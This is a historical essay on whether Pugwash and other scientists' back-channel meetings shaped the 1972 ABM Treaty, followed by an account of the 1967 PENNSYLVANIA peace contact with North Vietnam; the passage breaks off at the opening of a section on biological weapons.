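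Some later histories repeat earlier testimony without adding new witnesses. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government. He cites only a footnote in a 1984 chapter by Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official. The two publications therefore amount to one piece of testimony, although Garthoff was well placed to know and had attended the Washington meeting on 5 December 1967.

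### Small meetings and the Dartmouth Conferences

The scientists met one another at the main Pugwash conferences, but it was hard to change one's mind at a large meeting that had to publish a statement. Rotblat told Spencer that at the 1973 conference Vasily Emelyanov, who had run the Soviet atomic energy agency, signed a working group's statement as its convenor. A KGB man who arrived late then made him withdraw his name. Rotblat thought that Emelyanov never got over the humiliation.

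SADS had no public statement to draft, so its members could explore an idea without endorsing it. They could also go into technical detail and return to a question after consulting people at home. The December 1967 meeting ended with a list of twelve questions for further study, such as how to count ABMs against offensive missiles and what each side could check without inspectors. Participants agreed that the bilateral meeting was more productive than larger ones. Ruina thought that even this group was too big, and wanted a few people who could work things out at a blackboard.

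Repetition mattered because the argument was unfamiliar and the Soviets had good objections to it. Millionshchikov could dismiss the American paper with a joke over one breakfast, but several years of discussion gave him time to test it on Soviet specialists and come back with their objections, as Rotblat believed he did.

Even small meetings were not necessarily private. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025), the American physicist Richard Garwin recalled that all the Soviets sometimes left the room at SADS meetings in Moscow. Their colleague Yevgeny Velikhov assured the Americans that no word would be missed, and they understood that someone was recording them. Soviet scientists also had to assume that they were being recorded.

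The Dartmouth Conferences, which Norman Cousins started at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1960, also brought prominent Americans and Soviets together unofficially. The participants included writers, economists, businessmen and former officials as well as scientists, and they discussed trade, culture and relations between the two countries along with disarmament. The third conference met in Massachusetts during the Cuban missile crisis, and contacts made there led to Cousins's missions to Khrushchev. But after meeting in Leningrad in 1964, the conferences did not resume until 1969, so they did nothing to keep the discussion of ABMs going in the years when it mattered most. Few participants could analyse an exchange of warheads and interceptors, so the conferences were better suited to keeping influential people in touch than to persuading sceptical physicists.

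### Sakharov's letter

Some Soviet scientists reached the same view without attending any of these meetings. Andrei Sakharov wrote to the party leadership on 21 July 1967, a month after President Johnson and the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, had discussed ABMs at Glassboro, New Jersey. He urged the leaders to accept the American proposal that neither country build missile defences, arguing that no defence could stop a massive attack and that the richer United States would have the advantage in a race to build one. He enclosed an article on the subject and asked permission to publish it in a Soviet newspaper, but the leadership refused.

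Sakharov was still working on nuclear weapons, and the authorities would not have let him go to Pugwash. Spencer told Ruth Adams in *Reflections 1957-2003* that Sakharov's memoirs show little awareness that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov thought as he did. Sakharov had his own knowledge of weapons and could follow the American debate in print. In October 1964, for instance, Wiesner and the physicist Herbert York argued in *Scientific American* that no further military build-up could preserve a nation's security. A senator had the article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1964).

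Sakharov's letter suggests that Soviet scientists could learn the argument against ABMs without hearing it privately from Americans. Evangelista accepts that some Soviet critics of ABMs reached their views through reading and reflection, but he regards them as unusually independent people. Millionshchikov was a loyal official who had at first defended ABMs, and he had less reason to look for arguments against his government's policy. At the meetings he repeatedly heard those arguments from American scientists who were also criticising their own government's ABM plans. This probably influenced him, even if Sakharov had not needed such meetings to reach his view.

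## Why the Soviet leadership accepted the 1972 ABM Treaty

In June 1967 the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the case against missile defence that the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made to him in person. In May 1972 the Soviet government signed the ABM Treaty, which banned almost all such defences. In the meantime, several influential Soviet scientists had come to support limits on missile defence, and they may have persuaded their leaders. But the leaders also had other reasons to sign, some of them unrelated to scientists.

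### From Glassboro to Helsinki

McNamara made his case over lunch at Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 June 1967. President Johnson had been asking for talks on ABMs for three months and had brought McNamara to get them started. The following February, the National Security Council discussed what Kosygin had agreed to at Glassboro, and Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* collected the relevant exchanges. Kosygin told Johnson that countries had developed offensive weapons "beyond reason" and that these weapons caused far more tension than ABMs did. At lunch he asked what mankind could gain from giving up ABMs if both sides went on developing other weapons. He was still shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and he objected to this "commercial approach". The National Security Archive (2021) describes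 Kosygin as "bemused" by McNamara's talk.

Kosygin rejected the argument that defences were especially dangerous, but he did not reject the idea of limiting them. He said he would agree with McNamara if the two countries considered offensive and defensive weapons together, and both McNamara and Johnson assured him that they wanted this. Two days later he raised a different objection, that the wars in Vietnam and the Middle East had to be dealt with first.

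On 1 July 1968, the day they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the American and Soviet governments announced that they would hold talks on both offensive and defensive strategic weapons, as Kosygin had demanded. Nazarkin, who later led the Soviet delegation in strategic weapons talks, calls this a compromise. He writes that "in the long run" the American reasons reached Soviet leaders, but he doesn't say who brought them. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the SALT talks, which opened in Helsinki in November 1969.

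In the first round the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, told the Americans that ABMs could be destabilising. Kosygin had said nothing of the kind at Glassboro 29 months earlier. The White House did not realise how far Moscow had moved, as Burr (2001) shows in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, a collection of declassified American documents. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, thought the Soviets probably wanted a limited system to protect against third countries. President Nixon wrote beside this, "This is what they will insist on."

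### How the negotiators reached a treaty

Nixon had announced his own ABM system, Safeguard, in early 1969, with twelve planned sites, some of them protecting missile fields. In April 1970 his negotiators offered several proposals, one of which allowed each side to defend only its capital. Burr suggests that the White House may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have made it easier to ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. The Soviets showed interest almost immediately, and in August they confirmed that they wanted the capital-only option.

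This was awkward for Nixon, because Congress was paying for sites at missile fields and had little interest in defending Washington. In March 1971 the Americans proposed four sites for themselves and one for the Soviets. Petr Pleshakov, a Soviet deputy minister, questioned them sharply but good-naturedly, and his delegation considered the idea absurd. The Americans reduced their demand to three sites, then two. Kissinger admitted privately that August that he had "no military rationale" for defending missile fields. He kept the demand because the administration had asked Congress for those sites and because it put pressure on the Soviets.

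The talks on offensive weapons had stalled, partly over American nuclear forces in Europe. Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, used a back channel to get round the deadlock. On 20 May 1971 Nixon announced that the two sides would work out an ABM agreement and, separately, some limits on offensive weapons.

In 1964 and 1967 the Soviets refused to limit defences alone, but from late 1970 they emphasised ABMs, and in early May 1971 Semenov suggested finishing an ABM agreement first. The most likely reason for this change is that the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in land-based missiles, so an agreement on defences alone would no longer preserve a large American lead.

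The treaty of 26 May 1972 prohibited either country from defending its whole territory. The Soviets had proposed making this ban explicit, and the Americans readily agreed. Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one at a missile field, with up to 100 interceptors at each. According to Russian Life's *1972 ABM Treaty* (2008), the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, so that neither side could join them into a larger defence. The treaty also banned ABMs based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards, where they would be less useful for guiding interceptors. Each side would use its own satellites to verify compliance and take complaints to a joint commission.

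A 1974 protocol reduced the allowance to one site each. The Soviets kept Moscow and the Americans kept Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon closed. In the previous section's invented example, 300 interceptors let through only 44 of the 200 warheads that survived a first strike. A hundred equally good interceptors would let through about 133, even if they could protect the entire country from one site. NTI records that the United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002 to build defences that the treaty prohibited.

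### Who decided in Moscow

A small group made the important decisions. It included the party leader Leonid Brezhnev, Kosygin, and the members of a Politburo commission formed in 1969 to supervise the negotiations. An interagency group called the Five did the commission's detailed work. *The Big Five* (Savel'yev and Detinov 1995), a book by two participants in the process, takes its title from the commission's nickname.

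The Soviet defence industry had more say than the General Staff over which weapons the country built, and especially how many, according to *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995), which draws on interviews with retired Soviet officers, party officials and industrial managers. *Pravda told the truth* (Tigay 2012) says the missile defence programme owed much to lobbying by marshals and industrialists. The leadership expanded the programme after March 1961, when a Soviet interceptor hit a missile high above Kazakhstan. Scientists who wanted to limit ABMs were therefore opposing people with better access to the leaders.

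But the leaders of the Academy of Sciences, including Millionshchikov, a vice-president, had good access too. The Academy's president, Mstislav Keldysh, and other senior scientists knew members of the leadership and the arms control commission personally, and could speak to them without going through the Foreign Ministry. At one important meeting about offensive forces, Keldysh argued for a strategy based on deterrence. News of the private meetings could also reach the leadership through the officials who sat in on them and through the KGB.

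### Evangelista's argument

Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* makes the fullest case that the scientists mattered. He argues that groups working across borders sometimes played a crucial part in Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society. In his account, American scientists persuaded influential Soviet colleagues that ABMs were dangerous. Those colleagues explained the danger to Soviet leaders, who then became willing to accept strict limits.

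The first link is the strongest, since several witnesses agree that Millionshchikov changed his mind, though they disagree about when. There is also good evidence that the leaders noticed the public dispute between a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official at the 1967 Pugwash conference, and learned from it that their own experts disagreed.

Historians know that Soviet scientists had opportunities to argue against ABMs to Brezhnev, Kosygin and the commission, but they have very little evidence that any of them did, which is the weakest part of the case for the scientists' influence. Evangelista relies instead on the scientists' access and on the fact that the leaders became familiar with the stability argument during the same years that the scientists were making it. He also points out that the Soviet government itself began to use the argument, in public and in private exchanges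 with the Americans.

Semenov's remarks in Helsinki strongly suggest that somebody in Moscow understood the American argument by November 1969, but they are poor evidence that Brezhnev believed it. Diplomats often adopt the other side's vocabulary to show that they are ready to negotiate, and Semenov may have been doing so.

The Soviets had changed how they talked about missile defense before SALT bargaining began, and they accepted a capital-only limit within months of the Americans offering it. A good explanation therefore has to account for what happened between the lunch at Glassboro and the spring of 1970.

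### Doubts about the weapon and its cost

The simplest alternative explanation is that Soviet leaders no longer expected ABMs to work. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had significantly reduced its plans for defending Moscow. The CIA thought the probable reason was that Soviet planners had realised an attacker could saturate or exhaust the system. The multiple-warhead missiles the Americans were about to deploy would make both tactics easier. If Brezhnev's advisers had told him this, he could have agreed to the treaty without caring whether defences were destabilising.

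ABMs were also extremely expensive, and Kosygin told Johnson that his government wanted to reduce military spending. But the government kept funding large numbers of offensive missiles throughout the negotiations, so saving money was evidently not its main concern.

Neither explanation shows why the Soviets needed a treaty. A government that considers its own ABMs useless or too expensive can stop building them without signing anything. It needs a treaty only if it also wants to stop the other side. The Soviets also did not give up on the technology altogether. They kept the Moscow system and later rebuilt it, apparently with the full 100 interceptors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System*. In 1987 a Pentagon official told Congress that the Soviets had spent billions of dollars on missile defence, and American assessments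 still described the Moscow system as relatively easy to defeat.

Even if the Soviet leadership accepted the treaty because it doubted the technology, the Pugwash scientists may have contributed to the decision, since somebody had to tell the leadership that the ABM system could be beaten. But Soviet engineers could work this out from their own tests and report it as an ordinary technical assessment, without anyone attending a Pugwash conference.

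### Fear of an American defence

Fear of what the Americans might build better explains why Moscow wanted a treaty. The United States was richer, and Kissinger noted after the first round of talks that the Soviets were concerned about Safeguard. He and Nixon meant to use the system as a bargaining chip. One purpose of the four-to-one proposal was to make Moscow worry that Safeguard would grow into a defence of American cities.

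Safeguard itself was not very threatening, and Soviet officials were probably more worried about what might follow it in ten or twenty years. It survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because Vice President Agnew broke a tie. By January 1971, two of Kissinger's own staff thought it "highly unlikely" that Congress would pay for a defence of the whole country. They estimated that in the worst attack they expected in 1979, only about ten more missiles would survive with four sites than with no defence. Soviet officials followed the American debate over Safeguard closely, and Tigay found that they repeatedly brought up American dissent during the negotiations.

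This explanation overlaps with the scientists' argument. A Soviet marshal could easily see that an American defence might weaken Soviet retaliation. It was harder to accept the American scientists' argument that a Soviet defence could also make the Soviet Union less safe, because the Americans would respond to it. The treaty limited both sides, so we can't tell from the Soviet signature which of these beliefs led to it.

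Later Soviet policy suggests that the first belief was the stronger one. In the 1980s Moscow fiercely defended the treaty against the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a large, partly space-based missile defence. But in October 1991 Gorbachev said he was ready to discuss limited non-nuclear defences, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin proposed building a global system with the Americans, as Podvig (2000) recounts in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that even the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons did not reconcile the American and Soviet ideas of strategic stability. All this is only indirect evidence about 1972, when the Soviet Union had different leaders.

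### The wish for an agreement

Brezhnev and Kosygin badly wanted an arms control success. An agreement would improve relations with Washington and recognise the Soviet Union as an equal. According to Tigay, Soviet negotiators stressed equality above all else, and the newspapers celebrated it when the treaty was signed.

Brezhnev also seems to have dreaded nuclear war personally. At a military exercise in 1972, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" when he had to push a button, and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. The story comes from interviews in the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009). It is one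 man's memory, but it suggests that Brezhnev did not need foreign scientists to convince him that nuclear war would be a catastrophe.

The Soviets kept negotiating because they wanted an agreement, but this only partly explains why they settled on limiting ABMs. The American proposal of April 1970 probably mattered a good deal, because it let them keep the Moscow system, which they were already building, and give up only defences they had no firm plans to build. They were unlikely to find an agreement on offensive weapons that required them to give up so little.

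### What American officials told them

Soviet leaders could also have learned the stability argument from American officials. William Foster raised the idea of limits with Dobrynin in 1964, and McNamara explained the reasoning to Kosygin directly. If officials had already delivered the argument, the scientists may have added nothing.

Kosygin's reaction at Glassboro is some evidence against this. He heard the argument from McNamara, the most authoritative American official available, and took it for a sales pitch. Soviet scientists may have found it more believable from Americans who were also opposing ABMs at home. But Soviet officials had two more years to think about what McNamara had said, and may have come to accept it.

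After January 1969 the message from Washington was much less clear. That May, Kissinger advised Nixon that a complete ban on ABMs was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet ability to retaliate after an American first strike. The arms controllers saw secure retaliation on both sides as the main benefit of a ban, but Kissinger saw it as a drawback because he thought a president might be less resolute in a crisis if Soviet retaliation would be worse. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, disagreed and strongly supported a total ban. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage all at once in the ABM negotiations. In June 1972, however, Kissinger told members of Congress that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons. The scientists had been more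 consistent, which slightly strengthens the case that they, rather than the administration, got the argument across to Soviet leaders.

### A change in Soviet strategy

Soviet military thinking also shifted during the 1960s, according to the political scientist David Holloway, from pre-emption (striking first once an American attack seemed imminent) to deterring an attack by being able to retaliate. Half of the scientists' argument depends on this shift, because generals who plan to strike first will not object that missile defences reward doing so. Generals who rely on retaliation will worry about any defence that might stop the missiles that survived an American attack.

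Hines found that the change was incomplete. From a purely military point of view, Soviet officers still preferred to strike first, but they were deeply pessimistic about being able to, so they prepared extensively to retaliate or to launch their missiles on warning of an attack. He also quotes Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American SALT delegation, who dated Soviet acceptance of deterrence to 1963, before the breakfast at Udaipur. If Garthoff was right, the scientists were making their argument to a government that had already accepted its main premise.

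The military probably came to accept that premise by studying its own forces. Scientists may have helped, as Keldysh's speech suggests, but the change was too broad to attribute to a few dozen people at private meetings.

The last rival explanation, bargaining within SALT, accounts mainly for the details. Bargaining produced the separate agreements on defensive and offensive weapons. It also produced the odd rule that each side could defend its capital and one missile field, which the Soviets had proposed by September 1971. But it cannot explain why the Soviets were interested in a strict limit on missile defenses as early as the spring of 1970, before the two sides had traded anything for it.

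### Six claims about Pugwash

A 2022 case study, written partly for donors who might fund Track II dialogue, divided the argument that Pugwash influenced the treaty into six claims. Most of its evidence came from Evangelista's book.

| Claim about the dialogue | Rating of the evidence |
|---|---|
| It produced new policy ideas | No positive evidence |
| It changed participants' policy preferences | Strong |
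| Those preferences would not have changed without it | Weak |
| Participants changed policy by relaying ideas to their governments | Weak |
| It shared information and built relationships | None for sharing information, strong for relationships |
| It advanced solutions that both sides could accept | Weak |

These ratings seem about right. American scientists had developed the case against ABMs before they took it to Pugwash, so the dialogue spread an existing idea. According to the study, it was probably the meetings, rather than American journals, that changed the Soviet scientists' minds, because the journals discussed ABMs only in terms of American interests.

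The study then concluded that Track II dialogue can have "very large effects" on policy. A reader rightly objected that this did not follow from weak evidence about governments. The study had described two possibilities as about equally likely: Soviet leaders had already lost faith in ABMs and would have accepted limits anyway, or they were still optimistic about the technology and the scientists' warnings were crucial. On those odds, the scientists had at most an even chance of being necessary. Replying to another critic, the study's author accepted that the Soviets might have agreed to a similar American proposal during bargaining, though she thought this unlikely and said she had not looked closely at the negotiations.

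Even a fifty-fifty chance of having made such a treaty possible would be impressive for a series of private meetings. But the case studied was unusually promising. Soviet participants had excellent access to their leaders, who already had several reasons to want a deal, so the result is weak evidence of what an average dialogue can do.

Kubbig, who credits the American scientists with changing Moscow's position, makes a larger claim than the 2022 study. He regards Pugwash and SADS as an epistemic community that did much to lay the intellectual and political foundations of the 1972 agreements. But he thinks Pugwash alone was too limited a forum, and that the scientists needed SADS for their expertise to influence politics. He attributes their success to raising an important subject at the right moment, building lasting networks, and looking for interests the two sides had in common.

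The rival explanations account for much of the first of those conditions. The moment was right because the Americans were asking for talks, the Soviets were catching up in missiles and both countries had trouble making defences work. The same kind of contact achieved much less when circumstances were less favourable. In December 1989 eight leading Soviet scientists visited two American laboratories working on the Strategic Defense Initiative, at the US government's invitation. Nazarkin accompanied them and could see their professional interest, but he writes that the visit had no effect on the Soviet position.

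The scientists deserve part of the credit for the treaty. They probably helped Soviet leaders understand why limiting defences could serve both countries, and they gave Soviet specialists who favoured limits a respectable argument against the defence industry. This may have led to an earlier agreement or stricter limits. Showing that the scientists were decisive would require evidence such as a memorandum from Keldysh or Millionshchikov, followed by a change in Semenov's instructions. Without such evidence, fear of American defences, doubts about Soviet ones and the wish for an agreement could together explain why Brezhnev signed.

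### Whether the treaty slowed the arms race

The Americans who argued for the treaty expected it to reduce the demand for offensive weapons. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present* likewise describes it as an attempt to remove a powerful driver of the nuclear arms race. Yet the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing rapidly after 1972. The accompanying agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of missile launchers but not of warheads, and both countries put more warheads on each missile.

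The treaty probably made so little difference for two reasons. First, the scientists' model assumed that each side built weapons in response to the other, but Hines found that Soviet missile building responded relatively little to American actions, because the defence industry and other domestic forces drove it. The Americans did respond to Soviet defences, but partly to defences that did not exist. McNamara later wrote in *Long Road to Reykjavik* that his government had assumed Moscow's ABM system would spread across the whole Soviet Union, which was "reasonable--but perhaps incorrect". Second, by 1972 neither country had firm plans for a defence that could stop a full attack by the other, so there was no imminent race for the treaty to prevent.

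The treaty may have mattered more in the 1980s. The Reagan administration reinterpreted it to permit the development and testing of space-based defences, but the Senate insisted on the stricter reading, which Podvig says eventually prevailed. The treaty also made later agreements easier to negotiate, since the two governments had at least publicly accepted the same reasoning about missile defence. In 1991 the Soviet Union said it might leave the new treaty on strategic weapons if the United States broke the ABM Treaty. When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia did not carry out the threat.

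## What diplomatic cables show about the 1967 Vietnam peace contact

In June 1967, a Pugwash gathering in Paris led to a secret contact between the United States and North Vietnam, which American officials code-named PENNSYLVANIA. Scientists had spent years trying to persuade one another about missile defence, but in this case two Frenchmen carried messages between governments at war. American officials wrote down almost every exchange within a day or two, so historians can date each step.

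Those records took a long time to come out. When Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's study of the war, in 1971, he held back the four volumes on diplomacy because they were so sensitive, according to University of Texas Press, which later published them with a commentary. The government had already released a censored version before the press published them, according to *International Peace Initiatives*. The volume on this contact, *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 4* (2011), contains the messages and a day-by-day chronology. The Office of the Historian's *Index* lists more than forty further documents on the contact in the State Department's series *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

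### From Paris to Hanoi

Early that June a small group of Pugwash participants from the Soviet Union, Britain, France and the United States met in Paris to discuss the Middle East and Vietnam. The Americans were Paul Doty, the MIT physicist Bernard Feld and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor who advised the Johnson administration on the war. Kissinger and Herbert Marcovich, of the Pasteur Institute in Paris, agreed that Marcovich should go to Hanoi and sound out the North Vietnamese about negotiations. The Soviet participant endorsed the plan. President de Gaulle did not object, as long as the visit was unofficial.

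Marcovich had no standing in Hanoi, but his travelling companion, Raymond Aubrac, did. Aubrac, an official of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, had hosted Ho Chi Minh in 1946, when Ho was in France to negotiate with its government. Ho was now president of North Vietnam, and his prime minister, Pham Van Dong, told the visitors that they owed their visas to Aubrac's reputation.

They were in Hanoi from 21 to 26 July. Ho talked to Aubrac for fifty minutes, much of it about Aubrac's family. He remembered the first names of all three children and was sorry that Aubrac had sold the house, since Ho would have nowhere to live on his next visit to Paris. He left the details of negotiations to Dong.

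Dong met both Frenchmen twice. Marcovich suggested, as a private idea, that the United States stop bombing and that North Vietnam promise not to use the halt to increase its supplies to the South. Dong wanted an unconditional end to the bombing, after which he saw no obstacle to negotiations. He preferred a public announcement but would accept a halt without one. He also accepted that the first talks might be secret, and that some American troops would have to stay until a political settlement was complete.

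Kissinger questioned Aubrac and Marcovich within hours of their return to Paris. They already disagreed about what they had heard. Aubrac thought that the United States could stop bombing and invite Hanoi to talks a few days later, while Marcovich suspected that Hanoi would want a formal but secret assurance first.

### The American offer

Until that summer the American government had insisted on some act of military restraint, not just talks, in return for a bombing halt. On 11 August President Johnson approved a message for Dong that asked for less. The United States would stop its air and naval bombardment of the North if this would "lead promptly to productive discussions", and would assume that North Vietnam would not "take advantage" of the halt during the talks.

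Kissinger explained these phrases to the Frenchmen in Paris on 17 August. Taking advantage meant sending more men and supplies south than before, so Hanoi could apparently keep supplying its forces at the existing rate. "Productive" meant that the Americans did not want talks to drag on while the fighting continued, as they had in Korea. Kissinger also thought that a complete bombing halt would reveal the talks within three weeks. Johnson therefore offered Hanoi an alternative, a partial reduction in bombing during secret preliminary talks.

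The two messengers thought the word "if" in the offer sounded too conditional, and Washington agreed to change it to "with the understanding that", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. On 30 September Mai Van Bo, North Vietnam's representative in Paris, objected that the new words also amounted to a condition.

### The August raids

Marcovich and Aubrac wanted to take the offer to Hanoi themselves. On 19 August Kissinger, acting on McNamara's instructions, told them that the bombing around the city would change noticeably from 24 August, for their safety and as a sign of good will. The restriction would last about ten days. But American aircraft struck the Hanoi area on 21, 22 and 23 August. North Vietnam refused the two men visas on the 21st. Bo later said that the Frenchmen's second, urgent request had arrived on a day when the city was hit particularly hard.

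Johnson was under pressure to bomb more. On 5 August two of his advisers, Clark Clifford and General Maxwell Taylor, returned from a tour of allied capitals and recommended attacking all the major targets still off limits, except strictly civilian ones. They also wanted to shrink the protected zones around Hanoi and the port of Haiphong, according to documents in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1964-1968, Volume V, Vietnam 1967*.

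Kissinger explained that officials had chosen the targets for the raids before they learned of the July conversations. He said so few people knew about the contact that it was hard to reverse such decisions without revealing it. This is only partly convincing, because Johnson and McNamara both knew about the offer. Since they could restrict the bombing from 24 August, they could presumably have done so three days earlier.

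### Eight weeks with Mai Van Bo

Johnson's advisers had prepared for Hanoi's refusal. Cooper (1967), in *Memorandum for the Record*, noted on 22 August that the Frenchmen were to deliver the message to Bo if they could not get visas. They did so on 25 August. Bo called it "clearly significant" and promised to cable it to Hanoi. Over the next eight weeks he saw one or both of them repeatedly, sometimes at a few minutes' notice.

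| Date in 1967 | American action | North Vietnamese response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | Aircraft bomb Haiphong | Hanoi formally rejects the offer as conditional and calls it an ultimatum |
| 16 September | A new message denies any conditions or threats and says that the restraint around Hanoi has no time limit | Bo calls the channel useful but has no permission to meet Kissinger |
| 23 September | Heavy bombing continues outside Hanoi | Bo accuses the United States of a "two-faced" policy |
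| Late September | Kissinger asks for direct contact | Bo suggests that preliminary talks may be possible, then says they are not |
| 4 October | Washington waits for a substantive answer | Bo helps Marcovich draft a plan: an unconditional halt first, then an American proposal for a time and place |
| 8 October | Kissinger offers to give the exact date of a halt in advance | Bo still finds conditions in the words "prompt" and "productive" |
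| 17 October | Washington has nothing to add | Bo says Hanoi can neither receive Kissinger nor comment while the bombing is escalating |

Kissinger found the September reply baffling. He complained to Bo that the Americans were accused of applying pressure if they bombed near Hanoi and of issuing an ultimatum if they held back. Bo objected that a pause with an end date carried a threat to resume bombing, and the first two pauses did have end dates.

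Bo was much more interested in Kissinger's connections to the American government than in scientists. On 7 September Marcovich suggested that Bo might prefer to meet someone less close to the government, such as Feld. Bo said no and told him he wanted authority to see Kissinger. Two days later Marcovich offered to bring Millionshchikov to Paris to vouch for the mission, and Bo turned that down too. He later explained that he could meet private Americans whenever he liked, but needed Hanoi's permission to meet anyone who spoke for Washington or reported to it, which was why he could not meet Kissinger.

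Neither Frenchman was asked for technical knowledge or contributed any, but both needed to report accurately. Usually Marcovich or Aubrac took notes on what Bo said, one of them described the notes to Kissinger, and Kissinger telephoned the State Department. The Pentagon study concluded that both men were clearly committed to stopping the bombing, but found no evidence that this had distorted their reports.

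Marcovich and Bo disagreed about wording at least once. In early October Marcovich sent Kissinger a text describing North Vietnam's public promise to talk after a halt as a "solemn engagement". When Marcovich went back to confirm the text, Bo denied having used the phrase, but Marcovich insisted that his notes were clear. It is unclear from the American files whether Bo was retreating or Marcovich had strengthened what he heard.

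Hanoi also never clearly confirmed the July conversations, on which American hopes largely rested. In September Bo said that Dong's reported statements differed from the government's public position, and he asked Hanoi whether they were accurate. When Marcovich pressed him for the answer on 9 October, Bo replied with a French saying that means roughly that whoever does not say no agrees.

On 20 October Marcovich met Kissinger at the airport in Paris. Marcovich was delighted by a change of tense in the last sentence of Bo's latest message. Kissinger told him that if Hanoi wanted to negotiate, it could surely find a plainer way to show it. That evening Aubrac telephoned Bo and asked for an urgent meeting. Bo answered that there was nothing new to say and no reason to talk again, and repeated this each time Aubrac tried to persuade him.

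### The San Antonio formula

While the channel was still open, Johnson made its central offer public. In a speech in San Antonio, Texas, on 29 September, he said the United States would stop all bombing of the North when this would lead promptly to productive discussions, and that it assumed Hanoi would not take advantage of the halt. The wording was so close to the private message of 25 August that the Pentagon study calls both the San Antonio formula. The Frenchmen pointed the passage out to Bo the next day. He had not yet studied the speech but was glad to hear of the passage, because headlines in the French press had made the American position sound conditional.

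American diplomats then repeated the formula through other intermediaries but explained it inconsistently. In October they told the Swedish government that "no advantage" required some restraint, though perhaps not a complete end to infiltration. In November they told the Romanians that it meant no increase in infiltration and no attacks from just north of the border. Early in 1968 Clifford, by then Johnson's choice to succeed McNamara, told a Senate committee that Hanoi would presumably keep moving normal quantities of men and munitions until a ceasefire. This was close to what Kissinger had told the Frenchmen in August. The Pentagon study concluded that PENNSYLVANIA had achieved little except to clarify the phrase, and that later rewording had made it unclear again.

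The word "productive" also caused trouble. Bo took it to mean that Washington wanted to discuss its aims in South Vietnam. Three days after the contact ended, the American ambassador Charles Bohlen advised dropping the word because a communist government would think it was being asked to accept an American solution before talks began. As with the "small number" of inspections in 1962, each side had read its own meaning into an ambiguous phrase. Unlike in 1962, the intermediaries had written the phrase down and asked about it, but the two sides still did not reach agreement.

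### Whether the contact prepared the 1968 talks

McNamara later claimed that PENNSYLVANIA prepared the way for the negotiations that opened in Paris in May 1968. The dates partly support him. Washington had a full account of the Hanoi conversations by 2 August, and nine days later Johnson approved an offer that no longer required an agreed concession in return for a bombing halt. The visit was at least the occasion for that change and probably encouraged it. The new formula then shaped months of further exchanges. According to the Pentagon study, Hanoi probably believed by March 1968 that it had met the demands for prompt and productive talks, and it had partly met the "no advantage" condition.

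The contact is much harder to connect with the decision to talk. The study lists five channels between September 1967 and March 1968, and the last one active before the breakthrough was Italian. In January 1968 communist forces attacked most of South Vietnam's cities in the Tet offensive, which made Johnson's existing policy much harder to defend at home. On 31 March he stopped the bombing of most of the North without waiting for Hanoi to accept his formula, and Hanoi agreed to a meeting within days. The partial halt explains the timing better than anything Bo had said the previous autumn.

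Historians still disagree about whether direct talks could have begun much earlier. Some think Hanoi was not ready. The Pentagon study cites captured documents in which party leaders prepared their people to fight and negotiate at the same time, and North Vietnam was getting ready for the Tet offensive while Bo was receiving the Frenchmen. Others blame the bombing, and Bo said in early September that an answer would have been simple without the raids of 21 to 23 August.

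Bo had an obvious interest in blaming the raids, and the formal reply of 11 September objected to the conditions as well. The Americans later left the centre of Hanoi alone for at least six weeks, and Bo still did not get permission to meet Kissinger. This is some evidence that the raids on the city were not the only obstacle, but it does not show how Hanoi would have responded to a complete halt, since heavy raids continued elsewhere. The August raids probably did prevent Marcovich and Aubrac from making their second trip and explaining the offer to Dong in person, because Bo said that admitting them under such bombing would have discredited both his government and them. Dong might have rejected the offer anyway, because Hanoi wanted a halt without conditions and Washington was unwilling to stop without some assurance.

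Pugwash's part was to bring Kissinger and Marcovich together. Aubrac's friendship with Ho, which got the two Frenchmen into Hanoi, had nothing to do with Pugwash. The American offer also did not depend entirely on the Frenchmen. The instructions that Cooper noted on 22 August called for Ole Algard, the Norwegian ambassador in Peking, to take the same message to Hanoi whether or not they delivered theirs. According to the Pentagon study, Algard's exchanges with the North Vietnamese were probably the most reliable of all. Without Pugwash, Johnson would still have had a way to send his offer, but he would not have had the July conversations with Dong, which seem to have encouraged him to make it.

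## What technical studies and government reviews show about the renunciation of biological weapons

Herbert Marcovich, one of the two Frenchmen who went to Hanoi in 1967, also belonged to a group of Pugwash biologists who wanted to ban biological weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its own, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them for every country that joined. Henry Kissinger, now Nixon's national security adviser, managed the review behind the 1969 decision and was in touch with another of the biologists, Matthew Meselson of Harvard. Many of the review's papers are now public, so historians can compare the scientists' arguments with the reasons officials gave one another.

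### Weapons of doubtful use

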